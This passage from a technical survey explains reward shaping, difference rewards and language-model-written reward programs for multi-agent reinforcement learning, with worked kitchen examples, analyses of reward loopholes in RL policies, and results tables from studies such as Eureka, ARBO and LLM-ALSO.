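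The mistake can also create new equilibria, which potential-based shaping is supposed to prevent. Grześ stops the game of matching and mismatching after two steps. If the mismatching state has a large enough potential when the game stops, mismatching becomes an equilibrium.

### Difference rewards

Potential-based shaping can give an agent earlier feedback on its progress, but it leaves the shared task reward as noisy as before. Difference rewards reduce that noise by comparing what the team achieved with what it would have achieved without the agent.

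The idea comes from research at NASA on large groups of learning agents. Wolpert and Tumer (2011), in *Collective Intelligence, Data Routing and Braess' Paradox*, studied routers that each send data along the lowest-cost path for that data. Such choices can make everyone worse off. In their road-traffic example, six drivers split evenly between two routes, and each journey has a cost of 83 units. After a new road connects the routes, each driver again picks the lowest-cost path, and the cost of each journey rises to 92. In their network simulations, costs per packet were up to 32% higher with lowest-cost routing than with rewards designed for the good of the whole network.

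Let z stand for everything the agents do and G(z) for the team's score. The difference reward of agent i is

D_i = G(z) − G(z_−i),

where z_−i is the same situation with agent i's contribution removed.

Difference rewards need not add up to the team's score. Suppose a kitchen has a single order worth 20 points, and both cooks arrive at the counter with a finished soup. With only one cook, the team would still have scored 20, so each cook gets 20 − 20 = 0. Now suppose one cook has the onions and the other has the pot, as in Forced Coordination. With only one cook, there would be no soup, so each gets 20 − 0 = 20, and the two rewards add up to 40 although the team scored 20.

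The calculation normally holds the partner's actions fixed. If two cooks each put some of the onions into the same pot, removing either cook leaves the soup unfinished, so both get 20 points, even if one of them could easily have fetched all the onions. The difference reward measures what an agent added to what its partner actually did, not whether the team needed that agent.

### Factoredness

Wolpert and Tumer, in *Optimal Payoff Functions for Members of Collectives*, call a system factored if, with the other agents' actions held fixed, each agent's reward always ranks its actions in the same order as the team's score does. An agent in such a system cannot gain at the team's expense. A system that gives every agent the full team score is factored, but each agent must then pick out its own small effect on the score from everyone else's.

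Difference rewards are factored too. Since G(z_−i) does not depend on agent i's action, changing that action changes D_i and G by the same amount. Subtracting G(z_−i) removes much of the variation that the partners cause, so D_i more clearly reflects the effect of the agent's own actions.

Devlin, Yliniemi and colleagues (2014), in *Potential-Based Difference Rewards for Multiagent Reinforcement Learning*, tested difference rewards in a game where 100 agents choose between five sections of a beach. A section with x visitors is worth x·e^(−x/7), which is highest at 7 visitors. When a fourteenth agent joins a section, the section's value falls from 2.03 to 1.89. If the agent's reward is the section's value, it receives 1.89 and can't tell that its arrival lowered the value. Its difference reward is the change it caused, −0.13, which discourages it from choosing that section. In the experiments,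 agents rewarded with the value of their own section did poorly, those rewarded with the total over all sections did better, and those given difference rewards did best.

A factored reward leaves some causes of laziness in place. The beginner cook who gets in a skilled partner's way still learns to stay idle, because being active lowers its reward by the same 10 points under a difference reward as under the team reward.

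The proof can fail in tasks with many steps, because it requires that nothing agent i does affects the subtracted term. For example, where a cook stands at step 10 can affect where its partner is at step 50, and therefore what the team would score at step 50 without that cook. A difference reward calculated separately at each step can miss such effects. Devlin and colleagues point out that, by the converse theorem for potential-based shaping, difference rewards must change the equilibria in some tasks.

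### Combining the two methods

Devlin and colleagues combined difference rewards with potential-based shaping in two ways. Counterfactual as Potential (CaP) keeps the team's score as the reward and uses G(z_−i), the score without agent i, as agent i's potential. This potential changes as the other agents move, which the theorem for changing potentials allows, so CaP keeps the equilibria of the original task. It also needs no hand-written potential. DRiP adds shaping from a hand-written potential to the difference reward. It keeps the equilibria of the game with difference rewards, which may differ from those of the original task.

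DRiP learned best in the experiments. On the beach task, it converged 23.8 times faster than difference rewards alone, but its potential steered each agent to a particular section, in a pattern close to the best solution, which puts 7 agents on each of four sections and the other 72 on the fifth. With a potential that encouraged slight overcrowding everywhere, DRiP's final result was worse than that of difference rewards alone.

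A second test used a less informative potential. Four agents had to observe points near the corners of a grid, and the potential only encouraged them to move away from the centre. On a 100 × 100 grid, DRiP scored 196% higher than difference rewards alone. Agents with purely individual rewards also beat those with difference rewards there, probably because they rarely interfered with each other. In both tests, CaP did better than the plain team reward but worse than DRiP. The experiments used basic Q-learning, so they do not show how large the gains would be for neural-network learners such as MAPPO.

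### Credit assignment in the learner

Difference rewards require the designer to calculate what the team would score without a given agent, using a formula or a simulator. Other methods, such as VDN and QMIX, leave the reward unchanged and have the learning algorithm estimate each agent's contribution. Of these, counterfactual multi-agent policy gradients (COMA) is the closest to difference rewards. Its central critic estimates the return Q from the state and the joint action. For each agent, COMA subtracts a counterfactual baseline from Q. This baseline is the average of Q over that agent's possible actions, weighted by the policy's probability of choosing each one, with the other agents' actions held fixed.

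Suppose a cook hands over an onion with probability 0.25, and the critic estimates a return of 20 if it does and 0 if it does not. The baseline is 0.25 × 20 + 0.75 × 0 = 5. If the cook hands over the onion, its advantage is 20 − 5 = 15, and the algorithm makes the handover more likely. If it keeps the onion, its advantage is 0 − 5 = −5. A partner that played no part in the handover gets an advantage near zero, because its action does not change the estimate.

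Wolpert and Tumer had earlier proposed almost the same subtraction as a reward, under the name Aristocrat utility. They noted the difficulty that the average depends on the agent's current action probabilities, which change once the agent starts learning from the new reward. COMA avoids this by recalculating the baseline as the policy changes. Since the baseline does not depend on the action the agent takes, it does not change the average update, and the agents still learn to maximise the team's return.

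This approach is weak when rewards are rare, because the critic must learn from the rewards the team receives. If the cooks have never served a soup, the critic has not learned that a handover is valuable, and every advantage is close to zero. Urgun and Gungor make this point about COMA, QMIX and VDN, which all depend on a sufficiently frequent reward. Such methods can identify which agents contributed to a success, but they do little to help the team reach its first.

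### Generated reward programs

Most reward programs written by language models are free-form code, and none of these guarantees applies to them. Urgun and Gungor's programs take the task reward and features of the latest step, and return a number for each agent. Their system checks that a program runs, gives the same output for the same input, handles missing data and stays within set bounds, but not that the added reward comes from a potential function.

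Those checks could make even a reward based on a correct potential change the task, because the system enforces the bounds by clipping large values. Suppose a cook gains 2 points for picking up an onion, gains 2 more for carrying it to the pot, and should lose 4 for dropping it there. If the limit is 3 points per step, the cook loses only 3 and can gain 1 point each time it repeats the loop.

Wu, Zheng and Xiong (2026) restrict the language model to a potential-based template in *LLM-ALSO*. They do not assume that this leaves the task unchanged, because their potential also depends on a record of earlier events in the episode. For all these programs, the only way to find out whether a reward has distorted the task is to train a team on it and measure the task return.

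## How does a language model write a reward program?

The methods that generate free-form reward programs work by trial and error. A language model writes a program, a learner trains a policy with it, and the results go back to the model, which revises the program. Researchers developed this loop for single robots in 2023. Later work has mostly changed how the model uses the results of earlier attempts.

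### Generate, train and revise

The standard form of the loop comes from *Eureka* (Ma, Liang and colleagues, 2023). The system gives a language model, GPT-4 in most experiments, a short description of the task and the part of the simulator's source code that computes the robot's observations. This code shows which variables exist, such as the position of a fingertip or the speed of a joint. A script removes the rest of the code, partly to keep the prompt short. The prompt includes no example rewards or task-specific advice. The model has to write a Python function that returns the total reward and, separately, the value of each term.

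The model writes 16 reward programs independently of each other. The system trains a new policy on the reward from each program, using the same PPO settings every time. It then scores the policy with the task's own measure, such as the forward speed of a walking robot. This score doesn't include the program's reward, just as a team's task return doesn't include auxiliary reward.

The system next lists the task score and the value of each reward term at regular intervals during training under the best of the 16 programs. The prompt includes instructions for reading this list. If the success rate stays near zero, the model should rewrite the whole program. If a term hardly changes during training, the learner cannot optimise it as written, so the model should rescale, rewrite or drop it. If one term is much larger than the others, the model should shrink it. The model then writes 16 new programs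 based on the best one. After five rounds, the search returns the best program found.

When Ma and colleagues sent the language model only the task score, without the term-by-term summary, the average result on nine tasks fell by 28.6%. A low score shows that a reward failed, but not which term caused the failure. Revision also helped more than extra first drafts, as two rounds of 16 programs gave better results than 32 programs written at once.

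### An example with two cooks

Here is what such a program could look like for Forced Coordination, the Overcooked layout where cook 0 has the onions and cook 1 has the pot. It returns a total for each cook, whereas a program for a single robot returns only one.

```
function auxiliary_reward(old, new):
    handover = [0, 0]          # one entry per cook
    potting  = [0, 0]
    carrying = [0, 0]

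    if new.onions_on_counter > old.onions_on_counter:
        handover[0] = 1
    if new.onions_in_pot > old.onions_in_pot:
        potting[1] = 3
    if new.held_by[1] is "onion":
        carrying[1] = -0.1 * new.squares_to_pot[1]

    total = handover + potting + carrying    # for each cook
    return total, {handover, potting, carrying}
```

The simulator calls the function after every step with the states before and after it. Over four steps, the output might be:

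| Step | What happens | Cook 0 | Cook 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Cook 0 puts an onion on the shared counter | 1 | 0 |
| 2 | Cook 1 picks it up, two squares from the pot | 0 | −0.2 |
| 3 | Cook 1 moves to one square from the pot | 0 | −0.1 |
| 4 | Cook 1 puts the onion in the pot | 0 | 3 |

Cook 0 earns 1 point in total and cook 1 earns 2.7. The small penalty for carrying encourages cook 1 to take the shortest path.

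The program has a loophole. Cook 0 can take the onion back from the counter and put it down again, which earns 1 point every two steps, or about 100 points in a 200-step episode. The training summary would show a high value for the handover term, nothing for potting and a task return of zero. Given this summary, the model could rewrite the program so that cook 0 gets its point only when the onion reaches the pot. Cooks can't take onions out of a pot, so the loop would no longer earn anything. In the four steps above, cook 0 would then receive 0, 0, 0 and 1. However, cook 0 may take longer to learn the handover, because its reward now comes later and depends on its partner.

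### What goes wrong in the code

Some first drafts don't run. *Text2Reward* (Xie, Zhao and colleagues, 2023) checked 100 programs that GPT-4 wrote for ten robot tasks without seeing an example, and found errors in 13. Six used a variable that belonged to another kind of object, three referred to variables that didn't exist, three had syntax errors or mismatched array shapes, and one imported the wrong function. When the prompt included a similar solved example, 10 out of 100 programs had errors.

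Shape errors are common because fast simulators run many copies of an environment at once and store each variable as an array. With 1,000 kitchens and two cooks in each, the program has to return a 1,000 × 2 array of rewards. If it sums over the kitchens by mistake, it returns only two numbers. The simulator may stop with an error or, worse, give every kitchen the same reward without warning.

*Text2Reward* handles such failures by running each program before training and sending any error message back to the model, which corrects the code until it runs. This reduced the error rate from about 10% to almost zero. *Eureka* instead generates 16 programs per round, so that at least one is likely to run. If each program independently had a one-half chance of failing, all 16 would fail in only one of 65,536 rounds on average. In every environment that Ma and colleagues tried, at least one program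 in the first batch ran.

A program can also run but return useless values. A term such as 1/distance grows without limit as the distance shrinks, so a single step can outweigh the rest of the episode. *Eureka*'s prompt suggests passing terms through an exponential, since exp(−distance) lies between 0 and 1. But a bounded term can still outweigh the others if its weight is too large. If the carrying penalty in the kitchen program had a weight of 10 instead of 0.1, cook 1 would lose 30 points on the way to the pot and earn 3 on arrival, and would learn never to pick up an onion. An automatic check can enforce limits on the output, as Urgun and Gungor's does, but the right balance between terms depends on the task, and the model usually has to find it from the training statistics.

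Some mistakes pass every such check. Ma and colleagues print a program for a robot hand that turns an object, to show how the model revises a draft. The revised version adds a penalty for turning too fast, which applies at speeds above 0.5 and equals

0.2 × exp(−5 × (speed − 0.5)).

The penalty gets smaller as the speed increases. A speed of 0.6 reduces the reward by 0.12 points, while a speed of 2 hardly reduces it at all, so the penalty discourages slight speeding more than extreme speeding. The code runs and its values are bounded, and finding out whether the mistake matters requires a training run.

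### The first results

Ma and colleagues tested *Eureka* on 29 simulated tasks with ten kinds of robot. They report that its rewards beat the human-written ones on 83% of the tasks, with an average improvement of 52%. In their more detailed results, the 83% is the 24 tasks where *Eureka* matched or exceeded the human reward, so some may be ties.

The comparison partly favoured the human rewards, because the learner's settings had been tuned for them. But each human reward was a single program, while *Eureka*'s was the best of five searches with 80 candidates each, chosen by the same task score that decided the comparison. The first drafts were worse than the human rewards on average and overtook them only after revision, so the result is stronger evidence about the search than about the model's first guess.

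Twenty of the tasks come from Bi-DexHands, a benchmark in which two robot hands do things like throw an object from one to the other. A single policy controls both hands, so although the tasks look like teamwork, they don't require dividing credit between agents.

*Text2Reward*, published a month earlier, involves people more. An expert summarises the environment as a short set of Python classes, and after training, a user watches a video of the robot and comments in plain language. On 13 of 17 manipulation tasks, the generated rewards did about as well as expert-written ones or better. Xie and colleagues also taught simulated robots six new movements, such as a backflip, and judged from videos that each succeeded at least 94% of the time.

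One example shows why user comments help. The robot had to stack one cube on another and let go. The first program gave it up to 3 points per step for holding the cube in the right place, and 5 once the cube stood there by itself. The robot stacked the cube but kept hold of it, perhaps because early attempts to let go knocked the cube off and lost most of the 3 points. The user wrote that the robot should release the cube. The model added 3 points for an open grip at the target and a 3-point penalty for a closed one, and the robot then succeeded some of the time.

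Without such comments, the loop improves only what the task score measures. *Eureka*'s best reward for a humanoid robot made it run fast. When Ma and colleagues replaced the automatic summary with a person's comments on the robot's gait, it ran a little slower, but most of the 20 people who compared the two videos preferred the slower version. *Reward Design Agent for Reinforcement Learning* (Lee, Subramanian and colleagues, 2026) also criticises automatic methods for relying on coarse signals such as success rates.

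### Better use of past attempts

*Eureka* keeps only the best program from the latest round and that program's training summary in the prompt. If a round produces only worse programs, the model continues from the best of those, although at the end the system still returns the best program from all rounds. Most newer methods are designed to retain more from earlier rounds.

*R★* (Li, Hao and colleagues, 2025) separates two problems that *Eureka* has the model solve at once, which are choosing the program's structure (its terms and conditions) and choosing its constants. The carrying penalty in the kitchen program has a sensible structure, but with a weight of 10 it would ruin the training, and a search that judges only whole programs might discard it. R★ keeps a population of programs built from modules. The model changes a program's structure by improving, adding or removing a module, or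 by combining modules from two programs. Critics compare pairs of behaviours, and R★ fits the constants so that the reward agrees with these comparisons. In the paper's robot control experiments, R★ beat both earlier methods and human-written rewards.

Gao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *RF-Agent*, store every program in a tree, where each program's revisions are its children. To decide which program to revise next, the search starts at the top and repeatedly moves to the child with the highest value of

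(Q − Q_min) / (Q_max − Q_min) + λ · (√(2 ln(N_parent + 1) / N) + v).

Q reflects the task scores of a program and its descendants, so the first part favours branches that have scored well. N counts the visits to the program and N_parent the visits to its parent, so the square root favours neglected branches. The last term, v, comes from the language model's estimate of how likely the reward is to produce an expert policy. It helps early on, when nearly every program scores close to zero. The weight λ is unrelated to the weight on auxiliary reward. It shrinks during the search, so the emphasis shifts from trying new ideas to refining good ones.

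The model can then revise the chosen program by changing its terms, adjusting the weights, borrowing from high-scoring programs elsewhere in the tree, reasoning about the sequence of revisions that led to it, or writing something deliberately different. If the result crashes, the model uses the error message to repair it. It then rewrites its explanation of the program, because later revisions draw on that explanation.

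Chang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *R²E*, use a simpler memory, a pool of the five best programs so far. The language model plays three roles. The Explorer writes unusual rewards, the Guardian makes cautious improvements to the best program, and the Evolver combines two programs from the pool. Together they write 16 candidates per round. The Explorer writes most of them at first, and the other two roles write more in later rounds.

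Both studies report a normalised score, which is 0 for a policy trained only on the task score and 1 for one trained on the human-written reward. The high averages depend heavily on one task, in which a robot arm opens a cabinet. The policy trained on the human-written reward succeeds only 11% or 12% of the time, so a method that reliably opens the cabinet gets a normalised score of 8 or more. The last column shows the averages without that task.

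| Study | Method | Average score | Without the cabinet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues, 7 tasks | RF-Agent | 2.68 | 1.34 |
| | Eureka | 2.00 | 1.19 |
| Chang and colleagues, 6 tasks | R²E | 2.49 | 1.36 |
| | RF-Agent | 2.15 | 1.26 |
| | Eureka | 1.46 | 1.13 |

The methods rank in the same order, but the gaps between them become much smaller. RF-Agent had a larger advantage with GPT-4o-mini, a weaker language model, averaging 1.70 on the seven tasks compared with Eureka's 0.63.

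### An agent that plans its own search

Even a tree search leaves much of the information it gathers unused. In *Beyond Scripted Search*, Li, Tan and Wang (2026) recorded such searches on seven two-handed tasks and found that 77% of the 684 candidate programs neither improved on the best program so far nor appeared in a later prompt. Their method, Agentic Reward Black-box Optimization (ARBO), keeps everything and lets a language-model agent decide what to look at.

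The agent works in a folder with ordinary programming tools. One file lists every candidate reward program with its task score, how each reward term changed during training and any error message. A separate evaluation program writes this file, and the agent cannot edit it or run evaluations itself. The agent keeps notes in another file on suspected problems and changes to try. In a typical round, it reads the scores, inspects the reward-term curves of the best candidate, checks why a candidate crashed and writes the next batch.

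One part of the strategy remains fixed. ARBO tells the agent to try new designs for the first five rounds and then to refine the best one. After 20 rounds without improvement, it tells the agent to try new designs again for up to five rounds.

Li, Tan and Wang compared ARBO with five other methods on ten Bi-DexHands tasks, with the same language model and at most 128 candidates each. The average success rates were:

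| Method | Average success rate |
|---|---|
| ARBO | 0.918 |
| Eureka | 0.792 |
| ShinkaEvolve | 0.741 |
| RF-Agent | 0.707 |
| REvolve | 0.655 |
| R★ | 0.640 |

ShinkaEvolve is a general method for evolving programs. REvolve, by Hazra, Sygkounas and colleagues (2025), evolves a population of rewards and normally uses human feedback, but it had none in this comparison. ARBO came first on seven of the ten tasks and second on the other three. The paper's headline gain of 29.9% is over the average of the five other methods. The gain over Eureka, the best of the five, is 16%.

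In a power-grid task with very sparse feedback, ARBO's lead was larger, and most of the other methods never kept the grid running for a full four-week scenario. In traffic control, where each junction has its own learner and feedback arrives at every step, all the methods performed about equally. ARBO also needs a capable language model. Two of the five models tested performed poorly, particularly on manipulation.

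The table favours lucky runs because it reports the best score that each search found, and every candidate in the search trained with the same single random seed. Eureka also beats RF-Agent here but loses to it in both studies above, though the language models, tasks and settings all differed. The researchers had to rebuild R★ from its description because its code was not public. Comparing versions of ARBO is more informative. Removing the full record of past candidates hurt the search on every task where the researchers tested this, and it hurt more than removing the agent's notes.

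### The cost of training every candidate

A language model writes a program in minutes at most, but evaluating it takes a full training run. In Li, Tan and Wang's experiments, the average run took 23 to 134 minutes, depending on the Bi-DexHands task. For the slowest task, training 128 candidates one after another would take about 12 days. Xie and colleagues needed half an hour to ten hours to train each policy. *Eureka* used five searches per task, each taking less than a day on eight high-end graphics processors. RF-Agent finds better rewards with the same number of runs, but Gao and colleagues acknowledge that it does not reduce the need for repeated training.

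Because training takes so much compute, most searches also train each candidate only once. A mediocre reward can then win through a lucky run, which becomes more likely as the search tries more candidates. *Eureka* and R²E retrain the winner with five random seeds. This gives a fairer estimate of the winner's quality but can't recover a better candidate that was rejected after an unlucky run.

Some methods try to avoid a full training run for every candidate reward. Huang, Chang and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient Language-instructed Skill Acquisition via Reward-Policy Co-Evolution*, develop the reward and the policy together instead of retraining from scratch each time. Zhao, Hua and colleagues (2026), in *EvoNav*, use three stages to test rewards for robots that move through crowds. The first stage, which needs no training, checks whether a reward ranks recorded journeys in the same order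 as a simple rule that puts success first, then progress, then avoiding collisions. The second stage trains small policies briefly, and only the third trains full ones. The final robots reached their goal in 93.2% of trials, compared with 86.7% for Eureka. However, the first stage cannot detect a loophole that does not appear in any of the recorded journeys.

In *Progress Reward Model for Reinforcement Learning via Large Language Models*, Zhang, Gao and colleagues (2026) replace the search with a single interaction, in which a language model divides the task into stages and writes a function that measures progress through them. The method uses this function as the potential in potential-based shaping, so the guarantee for that kind of reward applies if the potential is zero when an episode ends. The method succeeded nearly always on two long robot tasks where the comparison methods succeeded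 less than 15% of the time.

A fast simulator also makes the full search practical. Rutherford and colleagues report one minute per training run for Overcooked, and at that speed 128 candidates would take roughly two hours.

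## How have reward programs been adapted to teams?

A team's reward program can give each agent a different reward, so whoever writes it also decides how to divide credit among the agents. Researchers began using language models to make this decision around 2024, and their methods differ mainly in how much the model decides. In some, the model writes free-form code, while in others it only judges whether an agent's action helped or sets the weights in a formula that people wrote.

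### Free-form code

Wei, Shan and Li (2025), in *LERO*, have a language model write two reward functions, one for each agent's own behaviour and one for the team's performance. Agent i trains on the mixture

R_i = α_i · R_local,i + (1 − α_i) · R_global,

where α_i lies between 0 and 1.

The weight α controls how strongly the agents compete. Suppose the local function gives 3 points to the cook who puts an onion in the pot, and the global function gives both cooks 3 points when either of them does. If both cooks have the same α, the cook who adds the onion gets 3α + 3(1 − α) = 3 points and the partner gets 3(1 − α), so adding it first is worth an extra 3α points. The cooks compete for the full 3 points at α = 1. At α = 0 both get 3 points whoever adds the onion, so they have no reason to race, but neither has a reason to do the work if the other will.

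The search resembles *Eureka*'s. In each of four rounds, OpenAI's o3-mini model writes three candidates, and the system briefly trains a team on each, then returns the best code and its results to the model. The tests used two tasks from the Multi-Agent Particle Environment, a set of simple games in which agents move around a plane. In "simple spread", three agents try to cover three landmarks, and a landmark with two agents counts only once. In "simple reference", each of two agents must guide its partner to a landmark. The score is the coverage rate, the share of landmarks that have an agent within 0.1 units.

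With MAPPO on simple spread, coverage rose from 0.24 to 0.747. However, most of the gain came from functions the model also wrote to add new features to the agents' observations. The table gives coverage on this task for three learners.

| What the language model wrote | MAPPO | VDN | QMIX |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 24.0% | 38.0% | 24.0% |
| Rewards, without the search | 32.0% | 33.3% | 32.6% |
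| Rewards, after the search | 32.0% | 36.6% | 34.6% |
| Observations, after the search | 74.7% | 58.0% | 34.0% |
| Both, after the search | 74.7% | 58.0% | 48.0% |

For MAPPO and VDN, adding new rewards to the new observations made no difference. With new rewards alone, VDN got worse. Wei, Shan and Li suggest that the rewards may conflict with VDN's way of dividing credit. That can't be the whole explanation, because on the simple reference task the new rewards alone raised VDN's coverage from 23% to 38%. The three do not report how many teams they trained in each condition, so some of the smaller differences may be due to chance.

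Unlike new rewards, the new observations would also require agents to share what they observe while carrying out the task. The prompt specifies a function that takes the observations of all agents as input, and the function printed for simple reference gives each agent features computed from its partner's observation, such as the partner's speed. A policy still needs these inputs after training, when a reward program is no longer used. Part of the gain may come from this sharing of observations.

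The final reward program for simple reference shows how much can depend on α. An agent's local reward rises as its partner gets closer to the partner's landmark, but the agent gets nothing for reaching its own landmark. The agent also gets 3 points per step for staying within 0.3 units of its partner, and loses 2 if it is more than 0.5 units away.

Suppose the partner has arrived and the agent is beside it, one unit from its own landmark. If the agent goes to that landmark, its local reward falls by 5 points per step because the closeness term drops from +3 to −2. The team reward rises by 37 points: 2 because the distance penalty disappears, 15 for the second arrival and 20 because both agents have arrived. The agent does better by staying with its partner if 5α is greater than 37(1 − α), which happens when α is above about 0.88.

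A free-form reward program can also let the learning algorithm divide credit among the agents. *An Automated Reinforcement Learning Reward Design Framework with Large Language Model* (Wei, Yi and colleagues, 2025) generates rewards for truck platoons, in which trucks drive close together to save fuel. Its system, PCRD, trains 100 simulated trucks on a network of 41 cities in eastern China. Depending on the scenario, the trucks choose how long to wait at each hub, how fast to drive, or both. The whole fleet receives a single reward, and the learning algorithm, QMIX, divides the credit among the trucks.

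PCRD first has the model answer questions about the simulator's code. This step raised the share of programs that ran without errors from 91% to 99%. GPT-4o, another OpenAI model, then writes four reward programs, and in later rounds it revises the best one in four ways: adding a term, removing one, changing the weights or starting from a different idea. Before picking the best program, PCRD discards any training run in which the score did not rise or had not settled by the end. This reduces the risk of building on a reward that did well in one evaluation by luck and then declined.

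PCRD's rewards beat expert-written ones in five of six scenarios and did about 3% worse in the sixth. Wei, Yi and colleagues report an average gain of 10%, but they divide most of the differences by PCRD's own score. Dividing by the experts' scores instead gives an average gain of about 12%. In the three scenarios where the trucks had to balance platooning against delays, the gains were 15% to 21%. When only platooning counted, the results ranged from the 3% loss to a 13% gain. The researchers say this is because experts find it hard to weight several goals against each other.

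Zhu, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *LAMARL*, use the model to write a starting policy as well as a reward. In their task, 30 simulated robots spread out evenly inside a shape, such as a letter, without colliding. The generated policy pulls each robot towards the shape, pushes it away from its neighbours and matches its speed to theirs. During training, each robot's actor maximises

Q − w · (a − a_prior)²,

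where Q is the critic's estimate of the return, a is the robot's action, a_prior is the action that the generated policy would take, and w is a weight. The second term keeps the robot close to the generated policy while it learns.

The generated reward is 1 if a robot is inside the shape, avoids collisions and has finished exploring the free space nearby, and 0 otherwise. A hand-written reward used for comparison has almost the same form. Robots trained with LAMARL covered 58.4% of the shape on average, compared with 56.3% for robots trained on the hand-written reward. Only LAMARL used a starting policy, so the rewards may explain little of the gap. When Zhu and colleagues removed the starting policy from LAMARL, training took about 1.9 times as long, and on some shapes the robots still collided after 4,000 episodes.

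### Language models as judges

A language model can also assign credit without writing a reward function. Lin, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Speaking the Language of Teamwork*, collect pairs of successive states and describe each pair from one agent's point of view. The model ranks the later state higher for that agent if it judges that the agent's action helped the team, and otherwise ranks the earlier state higher. The same pair of states can therefore count as progress for one agent and a setback for another. With a single ranking for the whole team, the model would have to weigh the good action against the bad one.

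A neural network then learns a score σ_i for each state from agent i's point of view. It treats the probability that the later state s′ ranks above the earlier state s as

1 / (1 + e^−(σ_i(s′) − σ_i(s))),

and adjusts the scores to fit the model's rankings. When the team trains, the agent's reward is the change in its score,

r_i = σ_i(s′) − σ_i(s),

or zero if the agent stays still. The language model does all its judging beforehand. In the three test tasks, it ranked between 1,000 and 4,400 pairs.

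The reward shrinks when the model answers inconsistently. Suppose the system asks about the same pair ten times and the model prefers the later state nine times. The best-fitting difference in score is ln(0.9/0.1), or about 2.2. If the answers split evenly, the difference is ln(1) = 0 and the agent gets no reward. Asking more than once therefore helps when a model guesses, but not when it makes the same mistake every time. In the experiments, teams learned slowly when the system asked a compressed version of the openly available Llama 3.1 70B about each pair once, but reached the best possible return when it asked twice.

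The prompt also tells the model to assume that the teammate will take the best action. Lin and colleagues give the example of two agents that must each press a different switch to open a door. If each waits to see which switch the other will choose, neither presses one. The assumption might also reduce relative overgeneralisation, because the model would reward a handover even if the real teammate usually fails to do its part.

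Lin and colleagues call their reward potential-based, but the usual guarantee for such rewards does not cover it. The formula omits the discount factor, and its exception for standing still means that gains and losses no longer always cancel. For example, an agent's move might raise its score from 1 to 3, and its teammate's next move might lower that score back to 1 while the agent stands still. Each time this happens, the agent gains 2 points and loses none.

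The researchers tested the method on the switch task, a rescue task and a game in which five pistons push a ball, with three training runs each. Teams trained with GPT-4o's rankings learned the switch and rescue tasks faster than teams trained with the hand-written rewards. The best language model for ranking varied between tasks. Rankings from the smallest Llama model failed to train a useful policy on the switch task but worked on the other two. In the piston game, teams learned more slowly with GPT-4o's rankings than with either Llama model's, because GPT-4o had some trouble with the physics. QMIX and VDN began to improve quickly only after more training steps than the comparison allowed, so the results are weak evidence of which method is best in the long run.

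Qu, Jiang and colleagues (2024), in *Latent Reward*, have the language model choose what to measure and let the team's results determine how much each measurement is worth. Their tasks give the team only a total score at the end of an episode. The model writes code that computes several factors at each step, such as an agent's distance from a target. A neural network, the decoder, turns the factors into rewards and learns to make these rewards add up to the total score. For one agent, it minimises the average of

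(R − Σ_t f(z_t))²

over past episodes, where R is the total score, z_t is the list of factors at step t and f is the decoder. In a team, each agent gets its own reward at each step.

For example, suppose the factors are the number of onions a cook passes to its partner and the number of steps it spends blocking its partner's way. In one episode, the cooks pass eight onions and block each other for ten steps, and the team scores 20. In another, they pass eight onions without blocking each other and score 40. A decoder that gives 5 points per onion and subtracts 2 per blocked step fits both totals. A cook who passes an onion then earns 5 points immediately, although the team's score arrives only at the end.

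This method can correct some loopholes during training, because the decoder keeps learning as the team does. If a cook repeated the handover 100 times without making soup, the decoder would predict 500 points for an episode that scored zero, and the next updates would lower the value of a handover. But fitting the total score does not ensure that each agent's share gives it the right incentive. A cook can still earn more reward by doing a job that its partner would have done better.

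Qu and colleagues tested the method with 6, 15 and 30 agents on two kinds of task, covering landmarks and chasing prey, with five training runs for each condition. Their teams did better than teams trained with earlier methods for spreading out a final score, and about as well as teams that received the true reward at every step, sometimes better. When the researchers gave every agent the team's average reward, performance fell considerably. The method therefore helped by dividing credit between agents as well as by rewarding them earlier. Few of the other studies test these two effects separately.

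### Weights on a fixed template

*LLM-ALSO* gives the language model much less freedom. Wu and colleagues apply it to Level-Based Foraging. The shaping reward is potential-based in form, and its potential is

Φ(s) = Σ_k w_k φ_k(s),

where each φ_k is a component that people wrote in advance, and the weights w_k are non-negative and add up to 1. A factor β sets the overall strength of the reward. The six components measure progress in collecting food, movement towards it, exploration of the map, readiness to load food together, the assignment of agents to different items, and stable behaviour late in training. The model chooses β, the weights and a general aim, such as early exploration, that limits which weights make sense. Every agent receives the same shaping reward, so the learner still has to work out who contributed.

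Two language models, a Critic and a Generator, share the work. The Critic describes what is going wrong, based on the team's scores and a summary of its behaviour, such as how often agents failed to load food or crowded around the same item. The Generator proposes new settings in response. For example, if the agents reach food but do not load it together, the Generator might move weight from exploration to joint readiness.

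The system first tries six settings and keeps the best one, along with the partly trained team. Training then pauses at two checkpoints, where the system copies the team and trains the copies briefly, typically for 300,000 steps. One copy keeps the current reward as a control, and up to six others train with new settings. The system scores each copy mainly on its average return over the trial and in the last few evaluations, with a deduction for unstable results. It adopts a new setting only if that setting's copy clearly beats the control, and training then continues from that copy.

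In one run with QMIX on the 10 × 10 map, the control scored 0.216 at the first checkpoint and the best new setting scored 0.383, so the system adopted the new setting. At the second checkpoint, the control scored 0.765 and the best alternative scored 0.767, which the system treated as a tie, so it kept the current reward.

Wu and colleagues compared *LLM-ALSO* with three alternatives: the task reward alone, the best of three hand-picked settings of the same template, and one setting chosen by a single language model and then kept fixed. Each cell in the table gives the highest task return during training, followed by the average return over training, which reflects how quickly the team learned.

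| Task | Learner | No shaping | Hand-picked | One model, fixed | LLM-ALSO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 × 8, 2 agents, 1 food | QMIX | 1.00, 0.47 | 1.00, 0.47 | 1.00, 0.53 | 1.00, 0.83 |
| | MAPPO | 1.00, 0.89 | 1.00, 0.90 | 1.00, 0.89 | 1.00, 0.92 |
| 8 × 8, 2 agents, 2 food | QMIX | 1.00, 0.53 | 1.00, 0.52 | 1.00, 0.55 | 1.00, 0.61 |
| | MAPPO | 1.00, 0.86 | 1.00, 0.87 | 1.00, 0.85 | 1.00, 0.86 |
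| Same, limited sight | QMIX | 1.00, 0.68 | 1.00, 0.73 | 1.00, 0.75 | 1.00, 0.76 |
| | MAPPO | 1.00, 0.86 | 1.00, 0.87 | 1.00, 0.87 | 1.00, 0.90 |
| 10 × 10, 2 agents, 1 food | QMIX | 0.85, 0.23 | 0.76, 0.20 | 0.83, 0.25 | 0.95, 0.32 |
| | MAPPO | 1.00, 0.84 | 1.00, 0.91 | 1.00, 0.93 | 1.00, 0.96 |
| 15 × 15, 3 agents, 4 food | QMIX | 0.05, 0.03 | 0.06, 0.03 | 0.05, 0.02 | 0.10, 0.04 |
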